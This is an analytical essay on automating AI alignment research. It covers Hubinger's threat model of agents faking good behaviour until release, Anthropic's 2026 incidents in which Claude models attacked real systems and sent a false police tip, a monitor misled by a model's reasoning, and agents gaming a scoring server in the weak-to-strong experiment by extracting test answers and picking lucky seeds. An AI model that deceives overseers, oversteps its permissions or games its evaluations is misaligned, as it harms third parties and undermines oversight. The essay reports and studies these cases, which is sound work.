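Hubinger's greatest concern is training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which rewards an agent for gaining money and influence. Enough of this training could produce an agent with lasting goals of its own, and most such agents would have reason to fake good behaviour until developers released them. Once an agent was faking, training would no longer correct its goals, because it would already be doing whatever training rewards. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem, and in November 2025 still considered it the most serious threat. Developers had done little of this training, so good audit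 scores were not evidence against the threat.

Hubinger also calls using AI for alignment research "a very good plan". His disagreement with Leike is narrower than the titles suggest and concerns the order of events. Leike expects the automated researcher to arrive while people can still follow its work, but Hubinger warns that aligning it might require solving some of the hard problems, depending on whether the researcher or those problems come first. A system that pursues research projects for months would need something like the long-horizon training Hubinger fears, though training on experiments probably rewards power-seeking less than training on running a business.

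Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that optimism had spread well beyond Anthropic by early 2026. One researcher had quit a safety job because more speculative alignment work seemed pointless. But Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, all said that current results don't extend to systems smarter than people.

### What the audits missed in 2026

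Between July and October 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude models acted on real systems without permission. These cases are a useful check on the audits because no auditor wrote the scenarios.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5 and a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the same series of tests, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.

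Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, called these "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That judgment relied on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. Anthropic revised it in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to take it as real. Anthropic now described the model as reckless and its reasoning as biased toward whatever let it continue. Anthropic also said that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

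Anthropic says its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the practice a mistake.

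Afterwards the researchers rebuilt the situation in their internal version of Petri. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12–39% for seven other Claude models. The tool could expose the fault easily once someone thought of the right hypothesis, which was also the hard part for the agents in AuditBench. Before the incidents, nobody had tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about being real and had no permitted solution.

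More realistic seeds might not have helped. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Anthropic had already started some of Mythos 5's audits from real coding sessions inside the company. The length of an audit may matter as much as the realism of its seed. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a study using Petri, stopped each audit after 30 auditor turns, while Opus 4.7 found the real company after more than 1,800 actions. Anthropic says it is extending its tests to runs of thousands of turns.

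The case also shows how an AI overseer can make the same mistake as the model it oversees. When Anthropic tested a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. With Mythos 5's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor, like Mythos 5, to treat nothing as real. The monitor is separate from Petri's judge, though a judge that reads a target's reasoning could make the same error.

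Test awareness can raise a model's measured rate of misbehaviour as well as lower it, so no simple correction will fix the score. The usual concern is that a model will recognise a test and behave better, but Mythos 5 mistook a real situation for a test and behaved worse. In a rebuilt version of the scenario, the model correctly treated the situation as fake in some way in every run where it took a severely harmful action.

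### What the cases can't show

A few incidents can prove that an audit missed something, but they can't establish how often such behaviour occurs, which the audits don't establish either. Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, reached real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, in a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Neither figure is a general rate for Claude, because each depends on how often the test gave the model a way out and a reason to take it. In both settings, the testers had asked for a cyberattack and switched off the safeguards that ordinary users get.

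The October disclosures describe behaviour that is much milder and closer to everyday use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases, all with minimal effects, such as a model working around a paywall or submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam.

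Haiku 4.5 dates from the months when scores were improving, but most of the models involved came later, so the incidents are weak evidence against the improvement that Leike described in 2025 models. They are stronger evidence against assuming that it will continue. On the rebuilt security exercise, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, at 31% and 33%, but no better than the older Opus 4.6, at 21%. The newer models did improve on a test of whether they try to break out of a closed environment, with attempts falling from 56% of runs for Opus 4.6 to none for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order, since it depends on details of the auditor. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models do better because of training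 or because they recognise the evaluation.

Leike's point about simple interventions is better supported. When the researchers gave a half-trained Mythos 5 extra training in respecting limits, it averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). As with blackmail, this fix came after someone had found the problem.

Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2–3% of the training episodes it checked for recent models. In the most common form, which made up 42% of the flagged cases in Mythos 5's training, the model decided that a violation was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it. In another 10.5%, the model explained away failures, for example by dismissing a failed test as an unrelated glitch when it could not work out the cause. A model that did automated research with either habit would produce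 results that look better than they are.

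## April 2026: Claude agents outscore researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, three months after Leike described alignment as increasingly solvable, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents looked for better alignment methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem OpenAI had posed in 2023 of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. In five days the agents scored far higher than two of the researchers had in seven. The co-authors included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who was the first author of OpenAI's prover-verifier paper.

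This demonstration tests claim 3, that AI can do alignment research, more directly than any earlier one. Anthropic released the code and data with a technical post, and on the same day published *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a news post for general readers. The two posts differ on several points that affect how strong the evidence is.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

The weak teacher was a Qwen chatbot with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a pretrained Qwen model with 4 billion. Both are open models small enough that each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The main task was to read two chatbot responses and decide which is better. OpenAI's methods had done worst on a task of this kind. Two other tasks were to judge whether a maths solution is correct and whether a program is correct.

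Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment for writing code and training models. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR, the share of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels that the idea had closed. There was no limit on how often an agent could submit predictions.

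The researchers gave each agent a short, vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents then proposed their own ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and decided what to try next. In earlier trials, the researchers imposed a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing. The agents did worse because this workflow led them to run full experiments on untested ideas. Without the workflow, they often ran a small experiment first to check an assumption.

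### Correcting an unreliable teacher

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of the simple ones, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. Another method, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", scored 0.75. It keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student's internal representations group similar texts.

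A third method, which scored 0.78, is the one the researchers later tried on a production Claude model. It treats the teacher as more reliable in some cases than in others.

1. The agent's program asks the untrained student which response is better, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the responses. It records which way the student leans, how strongly, and how much the wording matters.
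2. The program estimates how often the teacher makes mistakes on different kinds of example. Its clues are the teacher's confidence, the strength and steadiness of the student's lean, and whether the two models agree. It needs no correct labels, because it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most likely.
3. It combines the two opinions using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Each example gets a new label in the form of a probability.
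4. It trains the student on the new labels, then uses the trained student's predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again and revise the labels. The program goes through this loop twice.

Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance that response A is better, but the teacher picks B. On examples like this one, the teacher picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The new probability that A is better is

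(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

The label still favours A because the teacher's answers are unreliable on examples like this one. If the teacher were right 90% of the time on such examples, the same calculation would give 0.31 and the label would switch to B. OpenAI's confidence loss also mixed the two models' predictions, but in the same proportions for every example.

### From 0.23 to 0.97, and then to other tasks

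Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to the maths and coding tasks. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which are much less accurate for code than for maths.

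The last test was run on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of comparisons between chatbot responses. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found that the untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they elicited these preferences badly, because they made the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first. One attempt with one method can't show that the agents' ideas fail on large models in general, but this was the only test on a model of the kind Anthropic sells.

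### How unlimited scoring affects the 0.97

A test score is trustworthy only if nobody has used it to make choices. Machine learning researchers therefore usually compare versions of a method on separate data, called a validation set.

The agents never received the test labels, but they saw the test score after every attempt and used it to decide what to do next. Wen and colleagues first describe the 0.97 as a result on a "held-out test set" but later concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set". The second description is correct, because a test set is no longer held out once its scores have guided the search.

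Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If a method's true PGR is 0.5 and measurements vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 100 independent measurements will average about 0.75. Some agents exploited this deliberately. They trained models with many random seeds, the numbers that determine the randomness in training, then kept the highest-scoring model and used it to train the next generation.

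The 0.97 is unlikely to be mostly luck, because the best method also scored 0.94 on maths, a task it had not been developed on. This check is imperfect because the researchers adjusted the settings for maths. Scoring the method once on a new set of chat comparisons would have shown how much the search had inflated the 0.97, but neither post reports such a test.

The test data included questions from different sources than the training data, which should make it harder to score well by learning quirks of one dataset. But on the maths and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed gaming only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and gamed the score anyway.

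### Two accounts of the same experiment

| Subject | News post | Technical post |
|---|---|---|
| Method tried on Sonnet 4 | "most effective method" | A "top-performing" idea, listed at 0.78 |
| Methods tried on maths and code | The "two highest-performing methods" | "two representative ideas", with settings adjusted |
| Gaming reported | Choosing the most common maths answer; running code to see whether it works | Both of these, plus recognising which model wrote a program, picking lucky seeds and extracting test answers from the scoring server |
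| Response to gaming | Researchers "detected and disqualified these entries" | Researchers patched the environment, and agents found new ways to game it |
| Main conclusion | "certainly not a sign" of general-purpose alignment scientists | Automating this kind of research is "already practical" |

The most important discrepancy concerns Sonnet 4. According to the technical post, the method that failed on Sonnet 4 scored well below 0.97 on the chat task and was different from the winning method, which scored 0.94 on maths. In the news post, Anthropic calls both the "most effective method", so readers would naturally conclude that the winning method had failed in production. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against the winning method than the news post makes it seem, but neither post contains any evidence that the winning method works at production scale.

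The failures on Sonnet 4 and on code may have the same cause. In both cases, the method relied on an untrained model's judgments, which weren't useful. Wen and colleagues don't identify the method that failed on code, but it may be the 0.78 method, which fits the description.

The news post describes gaming accurately but omits the forms that matter most for the headline result. Both of its examples come from the maths and code tasks. The researchers had already chosen the chat task for the main experiment because agents kept finding ways to solve the other two without learning anything from the teacher. Only the technical post reports two other forms of gaming, picking lucky seeds and extracting answers from the server, which could raise the score on any of the three tasks, including chat.

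In the second of these, agents picked the five test questions they were least sure about and worked out the answers from changes in their score. Five answers may not matter much, since they would add at most 0.025 to the PGR on a test of 1,000 questions with a 20-percentage-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The attempt matters more as evidence about the agents, which tried to get the answers even though their task was to find a method that works without them.

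Anthropic says these hacks don't invalidate the results because it caught and disqualified the entries that used them. That is a reasonable defence for the hacks it caught, but none of the researchers had predicted any of them, and they can disqualify only what they notice. It is also unclear whether they disqualified entries that relied on lucky seeds, a hack that is harder to distinguish from ordinary trial and error than an agent ignoring its teacher.

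The conclusions in the last row are compatible, because Wen and colleagues limit "already practical" to problems with a measurable outcome, while Anthropic's denial covers alignment research as a whole. The technical post's claim is fair for small experiments like this one, where the search cost little and produced at least one method that worked on other tasks. It is less convincing for ordinary development, because Wen and colleagues acknowledge that using such agents at production scale "still faces significant challenges", even on problems with a clear score.

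### Two researchers for seven days

The human baseline is weak. The two authors adapted and tuned four existing methods, which is a normal way to establish a baseline, but the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also started with the authors' implementations of those methods. If the authors worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours combined, a seventh of the agents' total.

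A fairer comparison would recruit researchers who had not designed the experiment, ask them to find the best method they could, and give them the same computing power and access to the scoring server that the agents had. Anthropic improved one part of the comparison in August, when *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with 28 experienced researchers.

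The agents' result is still impressive. The best method's advantage on maths and code is hard to explain by a weak baseline alone, and $18,000 is a small sum for a research project. Even if the agents took seven times as many hours as the people, that may not matter to a company that can buy more agent hours. The experiment supports the claim that agents can find useful methods for a problem like this one at low cost, but it does not establish that they are better at the problem than people trying equally hard.

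People also did much of the research. They chose the problem, models and datasets, defined success, supplied the baselines and starting directions, and looked for cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites the experiment as an example of an early stage of automation. At that stage, agents try to raise scores on alignment metrics, and people judge whether the metrics still measure the right thing and whether the results hold elsewhere.

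Wen and colleagues apparently spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent thinking of them, which informally supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation. But they expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only outcomes, and they suggest training agents to explain their work legibly, as in the prover-verifier game. The unexpected hacks also showed that researchers can follow a method without knowing whether its score is legitimate.

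### Can volume replace taste?

Researchers sometimes argue that AI lacks "research taste", an intuitive sense of which ideas are worth trying. Anthropic replies that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate". Agents that run many cheap experiments could find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have guessed, or succeed with approaches that researcher would have abandoned. The agents did succeed with many approaches that the authors had expected to fail.

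The best result, a PGR of 0.97, came from a team of nine agents that started with separate, vague hints from people. Nine agents without separate starting directions soon converged on a few similar ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions. Their PGR was almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. The researchers ran only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck.

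They measured the convergence with Shannon entropy. Claude sorted each idea into one of 11 families, and the researchers calculated

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of agents working in each family. Nine agents in nine different families give an entropy of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If five agents work in one family and four in another, it is about 1 bit, and if all nine work in the same family, it is 0. Entropy fell quickly without the hints and stayed higher with them.

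Wen and colleagues make a slightly different argument from the news post. They write that it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity", and diversity fits their results better than volume does. They also suggest that thousands of agents could compress months of research into hours. That would work only if the agents kept exploring different ideas, and in this experiment people supplied some of the diversity.

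The agents showed a kind of judgement rather than pure brute force, though it was narrower than knowing which problem to work on. During development, Wen and colleagues compared them with an evolutionary search, which keeps and modifies ideas according to their scores. If a promising idea failed because its training settings were wrong, the search might drop the whole direction. An agent could read the training logs, find the fault and rerun the experiment.

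More important, trying everything works only when a reliable, easy-to-compute score can identify the successes. Without one, people have to assess every result themselves. Anthropic accepts this and concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. If so, people would still need taste, but they would use it to design tests.

Later evidence on taste is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from human researchers' ideas did not improve their results, which suggests that people's hints matter less than this experiment implies, at least on tasks with established benchmarks. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), which studied research agents creating benchmarks, found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Creating benchmarks is close to the work that Anthropic expects to become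 the bottleneck. The study also found that current agents could not locate hacks well enough, so people can't yet rely on agents to catch other agents' cheating.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still listed research taste as a human advantage "for now", but offered some evidence that the advantage was shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had led a session with Claude off course, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and the newer Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, the figures measure progress between models but don't show that models choose better than people.

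### From "4x" to "vanished in production"

Press coverage ranged from inflated to sceptical. On the day of the announcement, Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reported a "97% success rate" and wrote that Claude could do alignment research about four times as effectively as people. Both statements misread the PGR. A PGR of 0.97 is not a success rate, and the fourfold figure comes from dividing 0.97 by 0.23, two scores on one problem that took very different amounts of work to reach. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, also led with the agents outperforming people, but treated the reward hacking as a safety concern.

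The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* continues "and then the results vanished in production". The article explains the caveats well and reports the extraction of test answers, which the news post omits. But it repeats the news post's mistake about Sonnet 4 and says that Anthropic tried the winning method. The method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production, so "vanished" is a little too strong.

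In *Import AI 454*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, called the result a very early and tentative sign. He reported that it had failed to generalise and that humans had proposed the research directions, which he described as "the only meaningful role a human played". Two weeks later, in *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) cited the experiment among many pieces of evidence for a forecast that AI would probably be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He again mentioned the small scale and the lack of transfer, but argued that other benchmarks had also begun with modest results and improved dramatically within a year.

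Anthropic made the result sound larger in June than it had in its April news post, calling the experiment the "first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end". In April, the company had stressed that the problem had a single, objective measure of success, which is nearly the opposite of open-ended. In June, it acknowledged that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, but repeated Clark's point that setting the direction was the only meaningful human role, which leaves out the people who caught the cheating. It also wrote that the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to production-scale models, which understates the failure, since the gain was indistinguishable from chance.

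### From a scored problem to unscored ones

The authors chose this problem partly because solving it might help automate the rest of alignment research. The agents need a score to work towards, and much of alignment research has none. But if the agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains, developers could use it to train models to judge work that is hard to score. Anthropic's example is Claude's ability to scope research projects. People would give imperfect opinions of project plans, developers would use the method to train Claude on those opinions, and Claude would ideally learn to judge plans better than those people. It could then guide agents working on problems that nobody can score.

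The logic is sound if such a method exists. Wen and colleagues write that solving weak-to-strong supervision "in a general way" would make this possible. That is demanding, because the method would have to work with people as the weak supervisors. OpenAI's 2023 tests, in which the supervisor's mistakes were easy to copy, suggest that learning from people is harder than learning from a small model. Neither post reports a similar test of the agents' methods.

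A method that relies on the student's judgments has a further weakness on fuzzy tasks. The student's judgment of a research plan, for example, might reflect what sounds impressive to reviewers, and the 0.78 method would then treat the teacher's correct labels as mistakes whenever they conflicted with that judgment. Canavan and colleagues saw a similar failure with political claims.

Developers would also struggle to tell whether the training had worked. The agents found their methods by comparing hundreds of hours of attempts on a score that depends on correct labels. Research plans have no such labels, so nobody can calculate a PGR or choose between two methods that rate the same plan differently. Developers would have to choose a method on tasks with known answers and trust that it also works on research plans. The Sonnet 4 trial was an easy version of that step because it only moved a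 method from one set of chatbot comparisons to another, but the method still brought no measurable gain.

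## May 2026: The objection that the chosen tasks are the easy ones to score

The agents in Anthropic's April experiment were trying to raise a score that Wen and colleagues calculated from hidden labels. Most alignment research has no such score or labels. In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argued that this lack could lead a developer to release a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was safe, even if none of the agents doing the research was trying to deceive anyone. Their argument develops an objection that applies to nearly every demonstration since 2022, which is that developers have tested AI on the parts of alignment that are easiest to score.

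### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike drew the distinction behind this objection in *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*, a November 2024 essay. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result passes. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. *Lessons from Jan Leike* quotes his remark that fuzzy tasks are "often particularly difficult to evaluate reliably".

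Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though few people could write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically wrong. A model's skill at writing essays is little evidence about these tasks, because readers can judge essays well enough to train the model.

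The table lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's main demonstrations up to April 2026.

| Date | Task for the AI | What supplied the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Point out flaws in summaries | Flaws that writers had planted and described |
| 2022 | Help people with multiple-choice questions | An answer key |
| December 2022 | Choose the less harmful of two responses | Nothing; crowdworkers compared the finished chatbots |
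| May 2023 | Explain the neurons of GPT-2 | The neurons' recorded activations |
| December 2023 | Supervise a stronger model | Benchmark answers, chess solutions and recorded preferences, which the researchers kept from the student |
| June 2024 | Find bugs in short programs | Bugs that contractors had planted or already noticed |
| July 2024 | Write maths solutions that people can check | Known answers to school problems |
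| July 2025 to early 2026 | Find hidden goals, odd behaviour and sabotage in test models | The researchers who had planted them |
| October 2025 | Audit released models | Nothing; AI judges scored the transcripts, and people read the worst ones |
| April 2026 | Invent ways to train a strong model on weak labels | Test labels on a server outside the agents' sandboxes |

In eight of the ten rows, the researchers knew the answer or could measure it without the AI's help. In the other two, they relied on opinions about fairly easy questions, such as whether a chatbot had explained how to break into a wifi network. None of the rows includes a score for the task that worries Bowkis and colleagues most, which is deciding what all the evidence about a model shows when taken together.

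### From research results to a safety verdict

Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme much like Leike's. Copies of one model, Agent N, work with people to align the next model, Agent N+1. Their final product is an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates how likely it is that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1 and uses it to assess Agent N+2.

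The argument assumes that Agent N isn't scheming. It also excludes the case where nobody finds a way to align Agent N+1, because the developer would know about that failure. The remaining danger is a convincing but wrong assessment.

Such an assessment needs judgments that nobody can check. A developer can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests and models with planted flaws. Someone then has to judge how far each proxy result applies to the real model and combine many such results into one probability. Tasks that seem well defined also require similar judgments. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose what to look for, build a scenario, interpret the transcript and decide what to report.

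People make systematic errors in these judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. They corrected the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Psychologists correct their mistakes less well because their hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead developers to release a misaligned model before anyone found the mistake. Agents that learn from human feedback will also learn the errors in that feedback.

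Training then changes which mistakes remain. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If training eliminates every mistake that reviewers catch, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones are left. The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers catch only 18% of them, down from 50%.

AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't expect them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read that name. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow.

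The evidence that reviewers will miss more errors in AI-made research than in human research is suggestive at best. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But people caught this behavior in both cases. In OpenAI's prover-verifier pilot study, contractors became worse at judging wrong solutions as training went on, but the researchers had rewarded the model for misleading a checker. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-made research *could* contain more errors after review than human research does.

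### Five studies with one assumption

The remaining premise is that AI-made evidence is correlated, so that many results can be wrong together. Suppose a model is dangerous, and five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly declaring it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five declare it safe is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that all five rely on the same assumption and go wrong only when it is false, which happens 10% of the time. The chance that all five declare the model safe is then one in ten.

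Each study is as reliable as before, so a reviewer who measured the error rates of individual studies would see no difference. The developer sees five favourable reports in both cases, but they are much weaker evidence in the second.

Even a small shared weakness has a large effect. Suppose the common assumption has only a 1% chance of being false, and separate faults bring each study's error rate up to 10%. When the assumption holds, each study then errs about 9.1% of the time, and the chance that all five are wrong is

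0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091⁵ ≈ 0.01

The risk is one in 100, a thousand times the risk for independent studies. Almost all of it comes from the assumption, so making the individual studies more careful would hardly reduce it.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find Agent N+1 safe and all depend on the same theory of how models acquire their characters. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't fails at once. A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary of the paper compared this to the pricing of mortgage debt before 2008. Analysts had estimated how defaults were correlated using data from years when house prices only rose, so their models looked sound until prices fell.

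There is some direct evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend.

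*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two models agree, they may both be correct or may share an error, and their agreement alone doesn't show which. This weakens the common practice of having one model check another. The paper proposes a detector that reads both models' activations and ranks the claims they both accept by how likely each is to be a shared error.

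All of these studies use questions with known answers, and research conclusions may not be correlated to the same degree. Using models from several developers should help somewhat, but not with biases that human reviewers share or with an assumption built into the research method. A developer also can't avoid the problem by having an agent pick the few most important papers, because the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgment of what is important.

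### When the direct test is too dangerous

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), which began as a note to colleagues on the institute's alignment team, calls tasks "unsafe to verify" when they have a clear answer that nobody can safely obtain. For example, if a superintelligent system turned on its developers, everyone would agree that alignment had failed, but no one can run that experiment and then correct the training.

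Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients reveals whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. The trade-off is fairly mild for research that makes AI more capable. A developer could train a system to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a company. Each step is more direct and riskier, but even a reckless company might get several tries. Fuzzy work also eventually has measurable effects. A good document on company culture may raise profits, and a good idea for capabilities research should raise a benchmark score.

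Alignment research for superintelligence may have no test that is both safe and reasonably direct. Griffin is therefore concerned that agents could automate capabilities research first, and that alignment research might fall behind even if the alignment problem is solvable in principle.

A commenter replied that AI progress has been continuous, and that frequent releases make each step smaller. If so, developers can learn from small failures before they face large ones. Griffin lists continuity as one of the points the argument depends on. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos 5 gives some support to both sides, because the company's audits missed a serious fault, but the damage was limited enough for its researchers to study the fault afterwards.

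### Empirical and conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a more hopeful division of the field, based on how people evaluate the work. For some research, they only check whether a number has gone up. For what Carlsmith calls normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, they have no decisive experiment or proof and can only think and argue.

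Much alignment research is empirical in this sense and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating it. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in biology and other sciences. But some alignment research is conceptual, including identifying new dangers and criticising methods that nobody can test yet. People have a much weaker record of judging such work, and their disagreements about it tend to persist.

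Weak-to-strong supervision has involved both kinds of work. By 2023, people had done the largely conceptual part, which was deciding to use a small model to represent a human supervisor and to measure the share of a performance gap that was recovered. Claude's task in April 2026 was to raise that share. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent such measures themselves later. A flaw in a measure would then spread to all the research that used it.

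Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research can help people evaluate conceptual research. Agents could run many experiments on oversight methods, ways of detecting scheming, and how models' behaviour carries over from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't. Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that the first automated alignment researcher won't require major conceptual advances.

Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to fit the evidence together, but doubts that people will need much AI help with the concepts. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. They expect fitting the evidence together to become harder as agents produce more research, since there will be more results to combine and more hidden connections between them.

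### The case for scorable tasks

An experiment can't show that an AI did a task well unless the researchers know the answer, so Anthropic's researchers tested their auditing agents on models with planted flaws. Most of the experiments that critics Bowkis and colleagues propose also need a substitute task with a known answer. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that its problem was "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems "aren't nearly as neat".

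Leike goes further in *Alignment is not solved* and argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment:

- They can use PGR for scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and methods for getting true answers without labels.
- They can use automated audits for the alignment of models in production.
- They can use automated attacks for *control*, meaning safeguards intended to work even if a model is misaligned.

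In other areas, Leike would write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimise for it, and revise it until it was hard enough to game that the agents produced something interesting. He also says his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions that require taste, so automating the engineering would still let it do far more research.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks alignment research is too vague to automate at all. But each of these measures is a proxy, and deciding how far to trust it is the kind of judgment Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. PGR uses a small model in place of people, and audit scores did not predict how badly Mythos 5 would behave. The time a decision takes is also a poor guide to its importance, since a team might run experiments for months and then decide in an afternoon whether the results justify a release.

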